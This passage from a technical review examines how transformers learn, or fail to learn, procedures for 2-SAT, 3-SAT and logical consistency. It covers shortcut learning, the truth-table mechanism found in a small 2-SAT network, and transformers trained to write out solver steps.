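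To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the previous ones. They proved that L layers are enough for every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. The range triples at each layer because attention uses the stored information twice. Suppose each node has a record of all nodes within m steps. Two nodes up to 2m steps apart have overlapping records, and attention can detect the overlap. The first node then copies the second node's record, which reaches m steps further, so its range grows to 3m.

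Two layers can therefore cover nine steps, exactly the length of a ten-node chain, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure on chains. The researchers proved that 3^L is the limit if the weights are non-negative and the graph has enough nodes. Even without the restriction on weights, trained two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on nodes up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks up to 27, but both were unreliable beyond those distances. The graphs were undirected, so the exact limit may be different for the directed graphs of 2-SAT.

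Ye and colleagues found that the weights split into two parts. One follows edges and implements the algorithm. The other ignores which nodes are linked and uses only the number of edges each node has, called its degree. Degree is a useful shortcut in a random graph, where two nodes with many edges are probably connected. The shortcut fails on a graph made of two separate cliques, where every node has many edges but can't reach half of the nodes.

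The training graphs determine whether the algorithm or the shortcut dominates. If two connected nodes are further apart than the network can reach, the algorithm cannot mark them as connected, but the shortcut can, so training strengthens the shortcut. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut, because it marks too many of their node pairs as connected. The researchers proved this for their simplified transformer, assuming non-negative weights, a particular loss function and weights that treat all nodes alike.

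The analysis suggested removing graphs from the training data if their diameter exceeded the network's capacity. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 succeeded on the two chains and did better on the cliques. Removing too many graphs was harmful. A one-layer network can handle a diameter of 3, but it did not generalise to 3 after training on diameters of at most 2. Including a small share of graphs beyond the network's capacity did no harm.

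The network uses the shortcut here because some examples are too hard for it, whereas the shortcut in SimpleLogic arose because the number of rules predicted many of the answers. Training a transformer on 2-SAT might therefore work better if the implication chains were no longer than the network can handle, though Ye and colleagues did not test this.

### Writing satisfying assignments

In *Transformers Generalize to the Semantics of Logics*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to write satisfying assignments one symbol at a time, without writing out reasoning steps. The 800,000 training formulas had up to five variables and 35 symbols, and they could nest "and", "or", "not", "if and only if" and "exclusive or" in any order. A classical solver supplied one satisfying assignment for each formula. This assignment could leave out variables whose values did not matter.

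On new formulas, 96.5% of the transformer's assignments were correct, although only 58.1% were identical to the solver's. For "b or not (a and d)", the solver made a false and the transformer made d false, and either choice satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the meaning of the logic rather than how the solver picks assignments. On formulas of 35 to 50 symbols, the transformer was right 75.7% of the time, or 86.1% when the researchers encoded each symbol's place in the formula's tree instead of its place in the sequence.

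These results were impressive for 2020, but the task was fairly easy, because all the formulas were satisfiable and most had many satisfying assignments. Langedijk and colleagues also rebalanced this lopsided dataset by swapping the two sides of an operator at random in half of all cases. After training on the balanced formulas, the same kind of network scored about 94.5% whichever side was larger, but its score on longer formulas dropped from 73.7% to 67.9%. The longer formulas were lopsided too, so the earlier success on them probably came partly from this regularity.

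Langedijk and colleagues then made seven training sets, each missing one pattern, such as "not" applied directly to an "or". Where possible, they rewrote formulas containing the pattern instead of discarding them. For example, "not (A or B)" became "not A and not B", which has the same satisfying assignments. They tested the networks on short formulas built around the missing pattern. Networks trained on all the patterns solved at least 97.5% of these, while random guessing would have solved about 26%.

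Transformers did well when "not b" was missing from training, since they had seen "not" applied to the other four variables. They failed when "not" had never appeared before a particular operator. Without examples of "not (A and B)", the standard transformer answered "not (e and b)" by making both variables true, which would be correct only if the "not" were removed. An LSTM, a graph network and a transformer with tree positions all solved that formula. But none of the networks could solve even "not (a or b)" when training had no examples of "not" before "or".

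The transformers apparently learned a separate rule for each negated operator, although they treated variables as interchangeable. A correct procedure would compute the value of the part in brackets and reverse it, whatever the operator. These networks were small, with at most about 1.8 million parameters, and larger ones might not fail in the same way.

### Finding contradictions in simple English

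Other researchers trained larger language models to decide whether a set of English sentences is consistent. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) used rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", each equivalent to a logical clause. They took training problems from around the satisfiability threshold, where random problems tend to be hardest. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) report that this worked better than sampling problems uniformly, but that the models still did not reliably learn the different patterns of reasoning.

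Schlegel and colleagues studied several restricted forms of English. One form allows only sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", "No non-artist is a dentist" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist". Sentences with "every" and "no" are implications between literals, so one can find a contradiction by looking for paths in a graph. The researchers trained three language models from the BERT family on 60,000 random problems with 15 to 30 sentences each.

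The models reached 76% accuracy on this form of English, which is NL-complete like 2-SAT. They reached 93% on another NL-complete form, which adds verbs such as "admires", and 74% on a form whose consistency problem is far harder in the worst case. Worst-case complexity was a poor guide to accuracy. One reason is that most random contradictions were simple: even in problems with 30 to 45 sentences, they involved only 3.6 sentences on average.

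The researchers therefore built each problem around a chain of implications of known length. Reversing one implication in the chain made an inconsistent problem consistent, so consistent and inconsistent problems looked alike. The table gives accuracy on problems written in the simplest form of English.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | Random problems | 76 |
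| Random problems | Chains of length 2 to 6 | 65 |
| Random problems with long proofs | Chains of length 2 to 6 | 57 |
| Chains of length 2 to 6 | Chains of length 2 to 10 | 96 |
| Chains of length 2 to 6 | Random problems | 54 |

The last two rows cover only RoBERTa because the other two models failed to learn from the chains. RoBERTa handled longer chains than it had trained on, which looks like path-finding. But it did little better than chance on random problems, even though the training chains covered every type of contradiction that can occur in this form of English. It had learned something that worked only on problems built in a particular way. Models trained on random problems did best on chains of length two, while those trained on problems with long proofs did best on chains of length five.

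Models trained on long proofs correctly classified 100% of inconsistent problems with very long proofs, but only 68% of those with short ones. They also correctly classified only 57% of consistent problems, so some of their success on long proofs came from answering "inconsistent" too often.

### Adding numbers

In *Unravelling the Logic*, Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues (2025) added numbers to the sentences. For example, "At most 25 doctors are artists" and "At most 35 non-doctors are artists" together contradict "At least 100 engineers are artists". Deciding whether a set of such sentences is consistent is NP-complete. They generated 130,000 training problems near the satisfiability threshold, with 5 to 12 professions and numbers from 10 to 50, and labelled them with an exact solver. They trained two language models, Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and Gemma-2b (2 billion), and then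 changed one aspect of the test problems at a time.

| Test problems | Flan-T5-XL (%) | Gemma-2b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| New professions | 86.5 | 79.6 |
| Symbols such as P_1 instead of professions | 73.9 | 50.6 |
| Numbers from 100 to 500 | 85.3 | 79.1 |
| Numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 | 83.5 | 76.2 |
| Numbers from 100 to 5,000 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| 13 to 16 professions | 78.4 | 73.4 |
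| Extra sentences about unrelated professions | 72.1 | 68.6 |

Replacing professions with symbols does not affect the logic, but it reduced Gemma-2b's accuracy to chance because the model answered "inconsistent" almost every time. The results for numbers suggest that the models compared first digits to decide which number was larger, and Madusanka and colleagues also suspect that the models gave the first digit too much weight. This shortcut usually works when all the numbers in a problem have the same number of digits, but it fails when a problem mixes numbers such as 400 and 3,000. Both models did worse on such mixtures than on either narrower range.

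The drop caused by unrelated sentences is harder to interpret because some of the labels in this test may be wrong. The researchers assumed that adding consistent sentences about other professions could not change the answer, but it sometimes can when the sentences include numbers. For example, if at most ten people fall into each of the four combinations of doctor or non-doctor and artist or non-artist, there are at most 40 people in total, so adding "At least 50 engineers are lawyers" creates a contradiction.

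On ordinary test problems, Flan-T5's accuracy rose from 58% with 220 million parameters to 72% with 770 million and 89% with 3 billion. But all three versions showed a similar pattern of losses when the problems changed, so greater size had not removed the weaknesses.

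## The procedure found inside a small 2-SAT transformer

In all these experiments, researchers inferred what a transformer had learned mainly from its right and wrong answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a very small transformer on 2-SAT and examined its internal activations to find out how it reached its answers. They describe its method as "a simple parser followed by an approximate brute-force evaluation", meaning that the network roughly checks the formula against every possible assignment. They found no search for paths in the implication graph.

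A mechanistic interpretation describes a network's computation in terms of its internal parts. The researchers mainly wanted to define when such a description is valid. Their two test cases were the 2-SAT network and a well-known analysis of a network that does modular addition.

### A truth table with 32 rows

The network has two layers. It was trained on 60% of a dataset of one million satisfiable and one million unsatisfiable formulas, each with ten clauses over at most five variables. It classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

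The model could not have reached this score by memorising formulas, because its 1.2 million training formulas cover at most 0.14% of the about 848 million ways to choose ten different clauses from the 40 that five variables allow. Counting clauses would not help either, because every formula has ten.

With five variables, a truth table has only 2⁵ = 32 rows. A clause with two different variables is false only when both of its literals are false. That fixes two variables and leaves three free, so the clause rules out 2³ = 8 assignments. The formula is unsatisfiable when its clauses together rule out all 32 assignments.

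The running example does this with the fewest clauses possible:

| Clause | Assignments it rules out | Number out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| (a or b) | a false, b false | 8 |
| (a or not b) | a false, b true | 8 |
| (not a or c) | a true, c false | 8 |
| (not a or not c) | a true, c true | 8 |

The four groups do not overlap, so they cover the whole table. In the satisfiable twin, the eight assignments with a and c true remain.

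The clauses in a random formula usually rule out some of the same assignments. Each clause rules out a quarter of the 32 assignments, so ten random clauses leave an average of 32 × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 1.8. A network that uses the table must therefore often detect that only one or two rows remain.

### How the two layers divide the work

In the first layer, attention copies information about each clause's first literal to the position of its second literal. The vector at that position then represents the whole clause.

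The network needs this step because it cannot decide satisfiability by counting literals. Two sections ago, we saw that NeuroSAT could not distinguish the running example from a satisfiable formula: (a or b), (a or c), (not a or not b), (not a or not c). The two formulas contain the same literals equally often and differ only in which ones share a clause. Once the first layer has assembled the clauses, a truth table easily distinguishes the formulas, because setting a to true and b and c to false satisfies the satisfiable formula but not the running example.

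The second layer combines information from all the clauses. Palumbo and colleagues found 34 neurons in this layer that respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. The network then roughly computes an OR over these neurons, outputting "satisfiable" if any of them is active and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

A simplified neuron shows how one layer can check an assignment against every clause at once. For an assignment A, let v(A) be the number of clauses that A makes false. The neuron computes

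max(0, 1 − v(A)).

This is 1 if A satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The neuron can calculate v(A) as a sum over the clause vectors, without going through the clauses one at a time. With 32 such neurons, one for each assignment, the activations would sum to the number of witnesses, and the formula would be satisfiable exactly when that sum was above zero.

The trained neurons are less tidy. They do not correspond one to one with the rows of the table, and a neuron may respond to several assignments. A neuron of this simple kind cannot compute an exact OR over several assignments if attention just averages the clause vectors. Suppose a neuron should be active whenever "all variables true" or "all variables false" satisfies the formula, and consider three formulas that share eight copies of (c or not d):

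- With two copies of (a or b) added, "all true" satisfies the formula.
- With two copies of (not a or not b) added, "all false" satisfies it.
- With one copy of each added, neither assignment satisfies it.

The average clause vector of the third formula lies exactly halfway between those of the first two. The neuron's input is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, so if the input exceeds the threshold for the first two formulas, it must also do so for the third. The neuron will therefore be wrong about at least one of the three. A network that packs several assignments into one neuron will probably do so imperfectly.

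### Four axioms for a valid description

Researchers can easily read a familiar algorithm into a network's activations, so Palumbo and colleagues set out axioms that a description of the network's algorithm must satisfy. They borrowed the idea from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions of them.

The network t consists of successive parts t₁, t₂ and so on, and the description h consists of matching parts h₁, h₂ and so on. For the 2-SAT network, the description is a procedure that parses the clauses, then evaluates the formula under different assignments, and finally applies an OR. The function αᵢ translates the network's state after part i into the terms of the description, for example by turning a neuron's activation into "on" or "off", and the function γᵢ translates a state of the description back into activations.

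Write t≤ᵢ for the first i parts of the network, t>ᵢ for the remaining parts, and z for the network's real state just before part i. Each axiom requires an equation to hold for all but a small share ε of inputs x:

- **Prefix equivalence:** αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)). Running the description from the start gives the same state as running the network and translating the result.
- **Component equivalence:** αᵢ(tᵢ(z)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(z)). One part of the description, starting from the network's real state, matches the corresponding part of the network.
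- **Prefix replaceability:** t>ᵢ(γᵢ(h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))) = t(x). The network gives the same answer when the description replaces everything up to part i.
- **Component replaceability:** t>ᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(z)))) = t(x). The network gives the same answer when the description replaces only part i.

The prefix axioms detect errors that build up over several parts, while the component axioms show which part is at fault. If all four axioms hold, switching between the network and its description partway through the computation does not change the answer much.

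Equivalence alone does not rule out a useless description that translates every internal state to 0 and predicts 0 every time. Its predictions would match perfectly, but nobody could recover the activations from it, so it would fail the replaceability axioms.

Replaceability has the opposite weakness. Suppose a description searches the implication graph and turns on one of the 34 neurons if the formula is satisfiable. If the last part of the network responded correctly to that neuron, the output would always be right. The real network is right on 99.76% of test formulas, so the two would disagree on only 0.24%. The description would pass this test even though the network does not search the graph. Only the equivalence axioms would reject it, because it would turn on the wrong neurons.

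### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Palumbo and colleagues compared two ways of describing the 34 neurons. The first gives each neuron a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which assignments satisfy the formula. The second, simpler description gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active whenever at least one assignment on the list satisfies the formula. The table shows how often each description failed to match the neurons' activity, and how often the network's answer changed when the description replaced the real computation.

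| Description | Error in describing the neurons | Error when it replaces the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Lists of assignments | 0.309 | 0.0029 |

The lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the answer better. This is possible because most mistakes about individual neurons don't change the output of the OR. If three neurons have the same witness on their lists but only two are active on a particular formula, the lists wrongly predict that the third is active too, yet the answer is "satisfiable" either way.

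No assignment satisfies an unsatisfiable formula, so the lists never turn a neuron on for one. If the 34 lists together include all 32 assignments, they turn on at least one neuron for every satisfiable formula. Adding a true OR would then make a perfect 2-SAT solver, even if the lists described individual neurons badly. The measured error of 0.0029 is close to the 0.0024 expected from a perfect solver, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from the network's own mistakes.

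Decision trees can represent exceptions, such as a neuron that stays off even though an assignment on its list satisfies the formula. This makes them more accurate overall but also allows a more damaging kind of error. If only one neuron is active on a satisfiable formula and its tree wrongly predicts "off", the answer changes to "unsatisfiable".

In the replacement tests, Palumbo and colleagues also had to amplify the activations that they put back into the network. In a true OR, one active neuron would be enough at its normal strength. The need for amplification suggests that the real output depends on how strongly the neurons respond, and perhaps on several responding together. An on-off description loses this information, and amplification compensates by making each active neuron strong enough to determine the answer. The low replacement errors therefore show that the on-off pattern contains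 enough information for the right answer, but they are weaker evidence that the unmodified network combines the neurons with an OR.

The best evidence for the truth-table description is that particular neurons respond to particular assignments, which there would be no reason to expect from a path search. Here the better description still has an error of 0.182. The word "approximate" in the researchers' summary is important because the network's behaviour resembles evaluation by truth table, but neither description reproduces the neurons exactly.

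### A correct method with a narrow scope

Checking all 32 assignments is a correct procedure for formulas with up to five variables. The network carries it out with small errors.

The procedure does not scale, because it checks every assignment, and n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. Ten variables have 1,024, 20 have about a million, and 64 have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A transformer can do many checks in parallel, but it then needs enough neurons to represent all the assignments.

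The trained network cannot process a formula with six variables. It represents each literal by a token, and its fixed vocabulary has no tokens for a sixth variable or its negation. Adding them would not be enough, because their vectors would be untrained and the second layer would have to distinguish 64 assignments instead of 32. NeuroSAT does not have this limit because it uses no variable names.

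The number of clauses may also matter. The truth-table method works for any number, but a neuron that averages over the clauses needs a threshold suited to that number. One false clause changes the average by a tenth in a formula of ten clauses, but by a twentieth in a formula of twenty. With a threshold tuned to ten clauses, a twenty-clause formula with one false clause could be classified as satisfied. Formulas with fewer than ten clauses are easier to handle, because repeating a clause brings them up to ten without changing the answer.

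These limits make the result a warning against inferring a network's procedure from its accuracy. A score of 99.76% on new formulas is consistent with a path search, so someone who knew the standard algorithm for 2-SAT might have assumed that the network had learned it. Testing larger formulas could not have settled the question, because the network cannot read them.

### Why training had no reason to prefer the graph

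At five variables both methods always give correct answers, which is all that training rewards, so the outcome depends on which method is easier for a two-layer network to learn. The table is clearly easier because, once the first layer has assembled the clauses, the second can check all the assignments in one step, however long the chains of implications are.

A path search may need more depth. The implication graph has ten literals, so the shortest path between two of them can have up to nine arrows. The doubling method would take four rounds to cover that distance. The two-layer transformers of Ye and colleagues covered nine steps, but they received the links between nodes directly. If the 2-SAT network uses its first layer to assemble clauses, the one remaining layer would cover only three steps. This comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues used undirected graphs.

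Training on more formulas of the same size would probably make the truth table more accurate without making the model more likely to learn the implication graph. More varied formulas would not necessarily help either. The nested formulas that Langedijk and colleagues used were far more varied, but they also had at most five variables, so a table with 32 rows is enough for all of them. The implication graph of 2-SAT does not apply to most of these formulas.

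As variables are added, the table grows much faster than the implication graph. With 20 variables, a neuron for each row would require about a million neurons, whereas the graph has only 40 points. Even if the table became too large for the network, training might not produce a path search. The network might instead use statistical clues, such as how unevenly the signs of each variable are distributed. To favor a path search, the data would have to make those clues unreliable and include chains of implications of many lengths, all short enough for the network's depth to handle.

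### When transformers do learn to follow paths

Experiments on path-finding suggest that a transformer can learn a graph method when trained on suitable data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start point and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. This task is the same as finding the next step of a proof from rules such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", so it is close to following arrows in an implication graph.

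The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network must search ahead to choose correctly. Random graphs usually needed a lookahead of only one or two. A network trained on them did poorly on harder examples, even at a lookahead of five, which had occurred occasionally in training. So the researchers built a balanced dataset in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with graphs of up to 41 points, was nearly perfect on all their test sets. The implication graph of a 20-variable formula has about 41 points.

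The researchers then investigated how the network computed its answers. For a given input, they changed individual attention weights to find those that affected the output, then changed parts of the input to find what information each of those weights carried. The results fit a method in which every point stores the set of points it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. This is essentially the doubling method, and the network learned it from data that gave only the next point on a path.

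A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not remove the difficulty. Letting networks write out intermediate steps made training easier, but larger graphs remained difficult.

The task also leaves out two things that 2-SAT requires. The goal was always reachable, so the network never had to conclude that no path existed. And the graphs had no cycles, but the implication graph of an unsatisfiable formula always has one.

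Ye and colleagues' experiments do include unreachable points, and they also show that a network can learn a mixture of two methods. The researchers followed a one-layer transformer as it learned connectivity on graphs with eight nodes. For about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, the part of the weights that follows links and the part that counts them both grew. After that, the link-following part kept growing and the counting part shrank. When the researchers varied the training data, networks still classified the test chains perfectly if the link-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights, by a measure based on their squared size. A network can therefore contain remnants of the counting shortcut that do not affect its answers.

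Neither study trained a network on 2-SAT. An experiment that did could distinguish the two methods by the network's mistakes as well as by examining its neurons. If the network uses a truth table, it should have the most trouble with formulas that have only one satisfying assignment, because only the neurons for that assignment can signal "satisfiable". A network that searches for paths should instead struggle most when the shortest contradiction is long, regardless of the number of variables.

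## Transformers trained on the steps of a solver

A transformer can overcome its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps. Each symbol it writes takes a pass through all the layers, and every later pass can read that symbol, so the number of successive computations grows with the length of the text. To follow a chain of 1,000 implications, it can write the literals one after another, so that each pass has to follow only one implication. The text also stores results, such as the literals already reached.

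In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P with a polynomial number of written steps. These problems include 2-SAT and SimpleLogic at every size. Unless P = NP, any single transformer that solves 3-SAT needs more than polynomially many steps on some formulas. It could still carry out a search such as DPLL, which often needs fewer steps than its worst case. Such proofs show only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, researchers have trained transformers on the written steps of solvers.

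### A transformer built to run DPLL

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Pan, Ganesh and colleagues designed a transformer that decides 3-SAT by writing out a DPLL-style search. Its output lists the assignments in order and marks each one as a guess or a deduction, so that after a contradiction the network can find the guess it has to reverse.

With p variables there are 2p literals. The construction represents each clause as a list of 2p zeros and ones, with a 1 for every literal in the clause. It represents the current assignment by two lists of the same length. List T has a 1 for every literal that is already true, and list N has a 1 for every literal that is not false, which includes those without a value. Multiplying a clause's list by T or N entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of literals they share. Three checks then cover everything the search needs:

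- If every clause shares at least one literal with T, the assignment satisfies the formula.
- If some clause shares no literal with N, all its literals are false and the search has hit a contradiction.
- If a clause shares exactly one literal with N, that literal must be true. This is unit propagation.

The five-clause formula from the first section shows the checks at work:

(a or b or d), (a or not b or d), (not a or c or d), (not a or not c or d), (not a or b or not d)

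Suppose the network has guessed that d is false and a is true. The clauses then share 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 literals with N. The third clause forces c to be true. Once the network writes this down, the fourth clause's count drops to 0, which is a contradiction, so the network goes back and makes a false.

Attention can compare the assignment with all the clauses in one pass, so adding clauses doesn't increase the maximum number of steps. In earlier constructions, the transformer imitated a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and had to write at least one symbol for each of the machine's steps.

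For formulas with up to p variables, the transformer needs 7 layers, 5 attention heads and a parameter count that grows with p². It writes at most p × 2^(p+1) symbols, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. On random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, the longest runs that Pan and colleagues observed stayed below 8p × 2^(0.08p) symbols, or about 485 for 20 variables, because deduction settled most values without a guess.

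### Why one network covers only a limited size

The theorem provides a different transformer for each maximum number of variables and clauses. One reason is that the lists have an entry for every literal, so the network's vectors must get wider as variables are added.

Another reason is that attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax, which gives every position at least a little weight. Suppose the position the network needs scores one point higher than each of 319 others. If the network multiplies all scores by 2.5 before applying softmax, the right position gets only about 4% of the weight. If it multiplies them by 20, the right position gets more than 99.9999%. Longer formulas spread the weight over more positions, so a multiplier that works for short formulas can be too small for long ones.

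The truth table in the small 2-SAT transformer grows exponentially with the number of variables. In this construction, the number of parameters grows only with p², but the length of the generated text may grow exponentially. The construction is a procedure that works only up to a certain problem size.

To test it, Pan and colleagues wrote PARAT, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programmer describes operations on arrays in the style of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. PARAT breaks these into operations a transformer can perform, assigns them to layers and sets the weights. For formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, it produced a network with about five million parameters.

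This network answered all 102,000 test formulas correctly. The formulas had 4 to 20 variables and densities close to the threshold. A third were ordinary random formulas, a third were matched pairs, and a third were skewed, meaning that some literals occurred more often than others. The researchers also varied the multiplier in the attention scores. The network made no mistakes on the matched pairs when the multiplier was 17.5 or higher. At lower values, it made mistakes and became less accurate as the formulas grew.

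### Learning the search from examples

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, to write the same kind of steps. A conventional program solved the training formulas and recorded its guesses, deductions and backtracking. Each training set contained 500,000 formulas of one kind, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new formulas in the same size range.

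| Variables | Trained on | Tested on matched pairs | Tested on random formulas | Tested on skewed formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | Matched pairs | 99.88 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| 6–10 | Random formulas | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 6–10 | Skewed formulas | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| 11–15 | Matched pairs | 98.66 | 99.11 | 99.41 |
| 11–15 | Random formulas | 99.70 | 99.75 | 99.74 |
| 11–15 | Skewed formulas | 99.57 | 99.55 | 99.48 |

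Changing the generator made almost no difference here, unlike in the SimpleLogic experiments with BERT. Networks trained on random formulas even did well on matched pairs, where counting clauses does not help. This is good evidence that they had learned a method for formulas of these sizes. But the scores cover only the final answers, so they don't show that every written step was valid.

The trained networks did not generalize the method to larger formulas. When Pan and colleagues tested them on formulas with up to 20 variables, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training sizes, while the compiled network stayed at 100%. Unfamiliar variable names did not cause the drop, because the researchers had shuffled the names during training so that all 20 appeared.

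They suggest that the networks' learned attention was too diffuse for longer inputs, and they consider the failure consistent with their theorem. But the theorem only shows that their own construction needs a new network for each size limit. It doesn't rule out a better construction or explain what went wrong in training. Length itself may have contributed. A 20-variable formula takes at least 328 symbols before the first step. If the training steps were about as long as the compiled network's, a ten-variable example had at most about 315 symbols in total. Networks trained on the smaller range would then have met positions they had never seen in training.

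### Imitating a solver that learns clauses

In *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, Hyner, Dušek and colleagues (2026) used a more advanced solver, which stores a new clause after each contradiction. They trained transformers with about 9.5 million parameters on 1.2 million records of its work on formulas with 5 to 15 variables. The records covered the solver's main loop, unit propagation, and conflict analysis, which works out the cause of a contradiction. Whenever the network wrote a command to read the assignments or clauses, a program inserted them into the text, so the network did not have to remember the state of the search.

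The table shows how often a network trained on all three parts reproduced a record exactly.

| Part of the solver | 5–15 variables (%) | 16–25 variables (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.6 | 87.7 |
| Unit propagation | 96.9 | 65.0 |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3 | 47.1 |

A network trained only on conflict analysis did slightly worse on larger formulas, at 40.4%. Small error rates add up because solving a formula takes many calls to each part of the solver. On formulas of the sizes used in training, the solver averaged 8.2 calls to the main loop, 11.5 to unit propagation and 4.1 to conflict analysis. If errors were independent, the network would reproduce all of these calls correctly only about half the time.

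These preliminary results measure whether a network reproduces the solver's steps, not whether it can solve the formula, so a network could write a valid deduction in a different order and still be marked wrong. The average record also grew from 2,333 to 3,858 symbols on the larger formulas, close to the network's limit of 4,096, so length alone may explain part of the decline.

### The current state and the path to it

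A complete record of a search contains every abandoned attempt, but the right time to backtrack depends only on the current state. Phua and colleagues illustrate this with a formula of three variables:

(a or b or c), (not a or not b), (not a or b or not c), (a or not b or not c)

1. The network guesses that a is true. An external program, the propagator, uses the second clause to make b false. There is no contradiction, so the search should continue.
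2. The network guesses that c is true. This makes every literal in the third clause false, so the network should backtrack.
3. The search tries c false instead, which satisfies all four clauses.

Complete unit propagation would already have made c false in the first step. The example leaves this deduction out to produce a contradiction.

The network chose the next variable and its value, and decided whether to continue or backtrack after a contradiction. The propagator made the deductions, detected contradictions, carried out the jumps back and recorded the current state. This division of work made the task much easier than the one Pan and colleagues set, where the network made its own deductions.

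Phua and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 5,000 recorded searches containing about 150,000 decisions. An ordinary transformer could look back at all earlier steps, while a restricted version could see only the formula and the current step. The researchers tested both on 200 satisfiable formulas with 50 variables and four clauses per variable, once with the past steps in the text and once without them. They also tested two networks trained on individual states instead of complete searches.

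| Network | Solved with past steps kept (%) | Solved with past steps removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Restricted transformer | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0 |
| Small network trained on features of the state | not tested | 99.2 |

The ordinary design could make good decisions, since it solved 93.0% after training on single states. Training on complete searches led it to rely on earlier states. The small network solved 99.2%, which confirms that the current state contained enough information.

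The restricted transformer did much worse when the past steps were kept, even though it could not read them. The researchers' explanation is that the growing text pushed the current step to positions beyond those in training. The limit on text length may also have contributed, because 70% of these searches ran out of space before finding a solution.

Removing the history also gives the ordinary transformer a kind of input it rarely saw in training, which could account for some of its collapse. A fairer test keeps the state the same and swaps one real history for another. Over 28,420 such pairs, the ordinary transformer chose the same action 71% of the time, and the restricted one did so 100% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, because two different variables can both be reasonable guesses.

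Phua and colleagues therefore also tested the decision to backtrack by itself. They compared states that contained a contradiction with states that didn't, and measured how often a network scored backtracking higher for the state with the contradiction. When the input included the past steps, the ordinary transformer ranked 94% of these pairs correctly and the restricted one 90%. Without the past steps, the ordinary transformer fell to 77%, while the restricted one stayed at 90%. The ordinary transformer had come to rely on clues in the history that were useful during training.

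Hiding past steps works only if the current step contains the whole state. When the records named the variables without giving their values, the restricted transformer solved 4.7% of formulas with past steps kept, and the ordinary one solved 18.2%, presumably by recovering some of the missing values from earlier steps. The step-by-step system that succeeded on SimpleLogic also gave its network an up-to-date list of facts. For language models, the researchers suggest replacing the text after each step with a description of the current state, but they did not test this.

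### What the network left to the propagator

Without the propagator, every model solved almost nothing. Transformers can learn to make their own deductions, as Pan and colleagues' networks did. But those networks were trained on 500,000 formulas with at most 15 variables each, while these models were trained on 5,000 formulas with 50 variables each.

The propagator also contributed much to the successful runs. With the propagator and simple backtracking, a rule that chose variables at random solved all the 50-variable formulas. The restricted transformer's 93.4% is therefore informative about its use of history, but not a good result for a solver. All the test formulas were satisfiable, so the network never had to complete a search to prove one unsatisfiable.

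The networks learned to react to contradictions that the propagator had already exposed. Recognising a dead end earlier, when no clause is false yet but the current assignment can no longer be extended to a satisfying one, is much harder. In general, it requires deciding whether the rest of the formula is satisfiable, which is the same kind of problem as the original.

Phua and colleagues trained two networks to predict such dead ends. With their normal settings, neither ever made the search turn back. When the researchers adjusted them to do so more readily, the search discarded branches that still contained witnesses and solved fewer formulas. The training examples came from the solver's searches, which rarely visited states like those the transformer reached. The researchers also suspect that the features they supplied did not show which states were hopeless.

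Wrongly rejecting a state that could still lead to a witness does more damage than overlooking a dead end. The researchers measured this by adding errors to an exact check for dead ends. When the check wrongly rejected 10% of the states that could still lead to a witness, the search solved 89% of formulas. At 20% it solved 56%, and at 30% it solved 17%. Overlooking half of the dead ends did not reduce the number solved, because the search ran into the contradictions later.

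The difference arises because one wrong rejection can permanently cut off a witness. If a path to a witness takes 20 decisions and each has a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, the path survives with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The actual results were better because many formulas had more than one path to a witness.

### Which proofs benefit from written steps

Writing out steps can also make results worse. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compared language models that wrote a proof before answering with models that answered directly. The models had to decide whether a statement of propositional logic is true for every assignment, which is the same as deciding whether its negation is unsatisfiable. The dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements and 95 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check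 them.

The researchers described each group of statements by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different states that a proof passes through, including those in failed attempts. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. A broad and shallow group resembles a boule, a round loaf, and a narrow and deep one resembles a baguette. The dataset has four groups:

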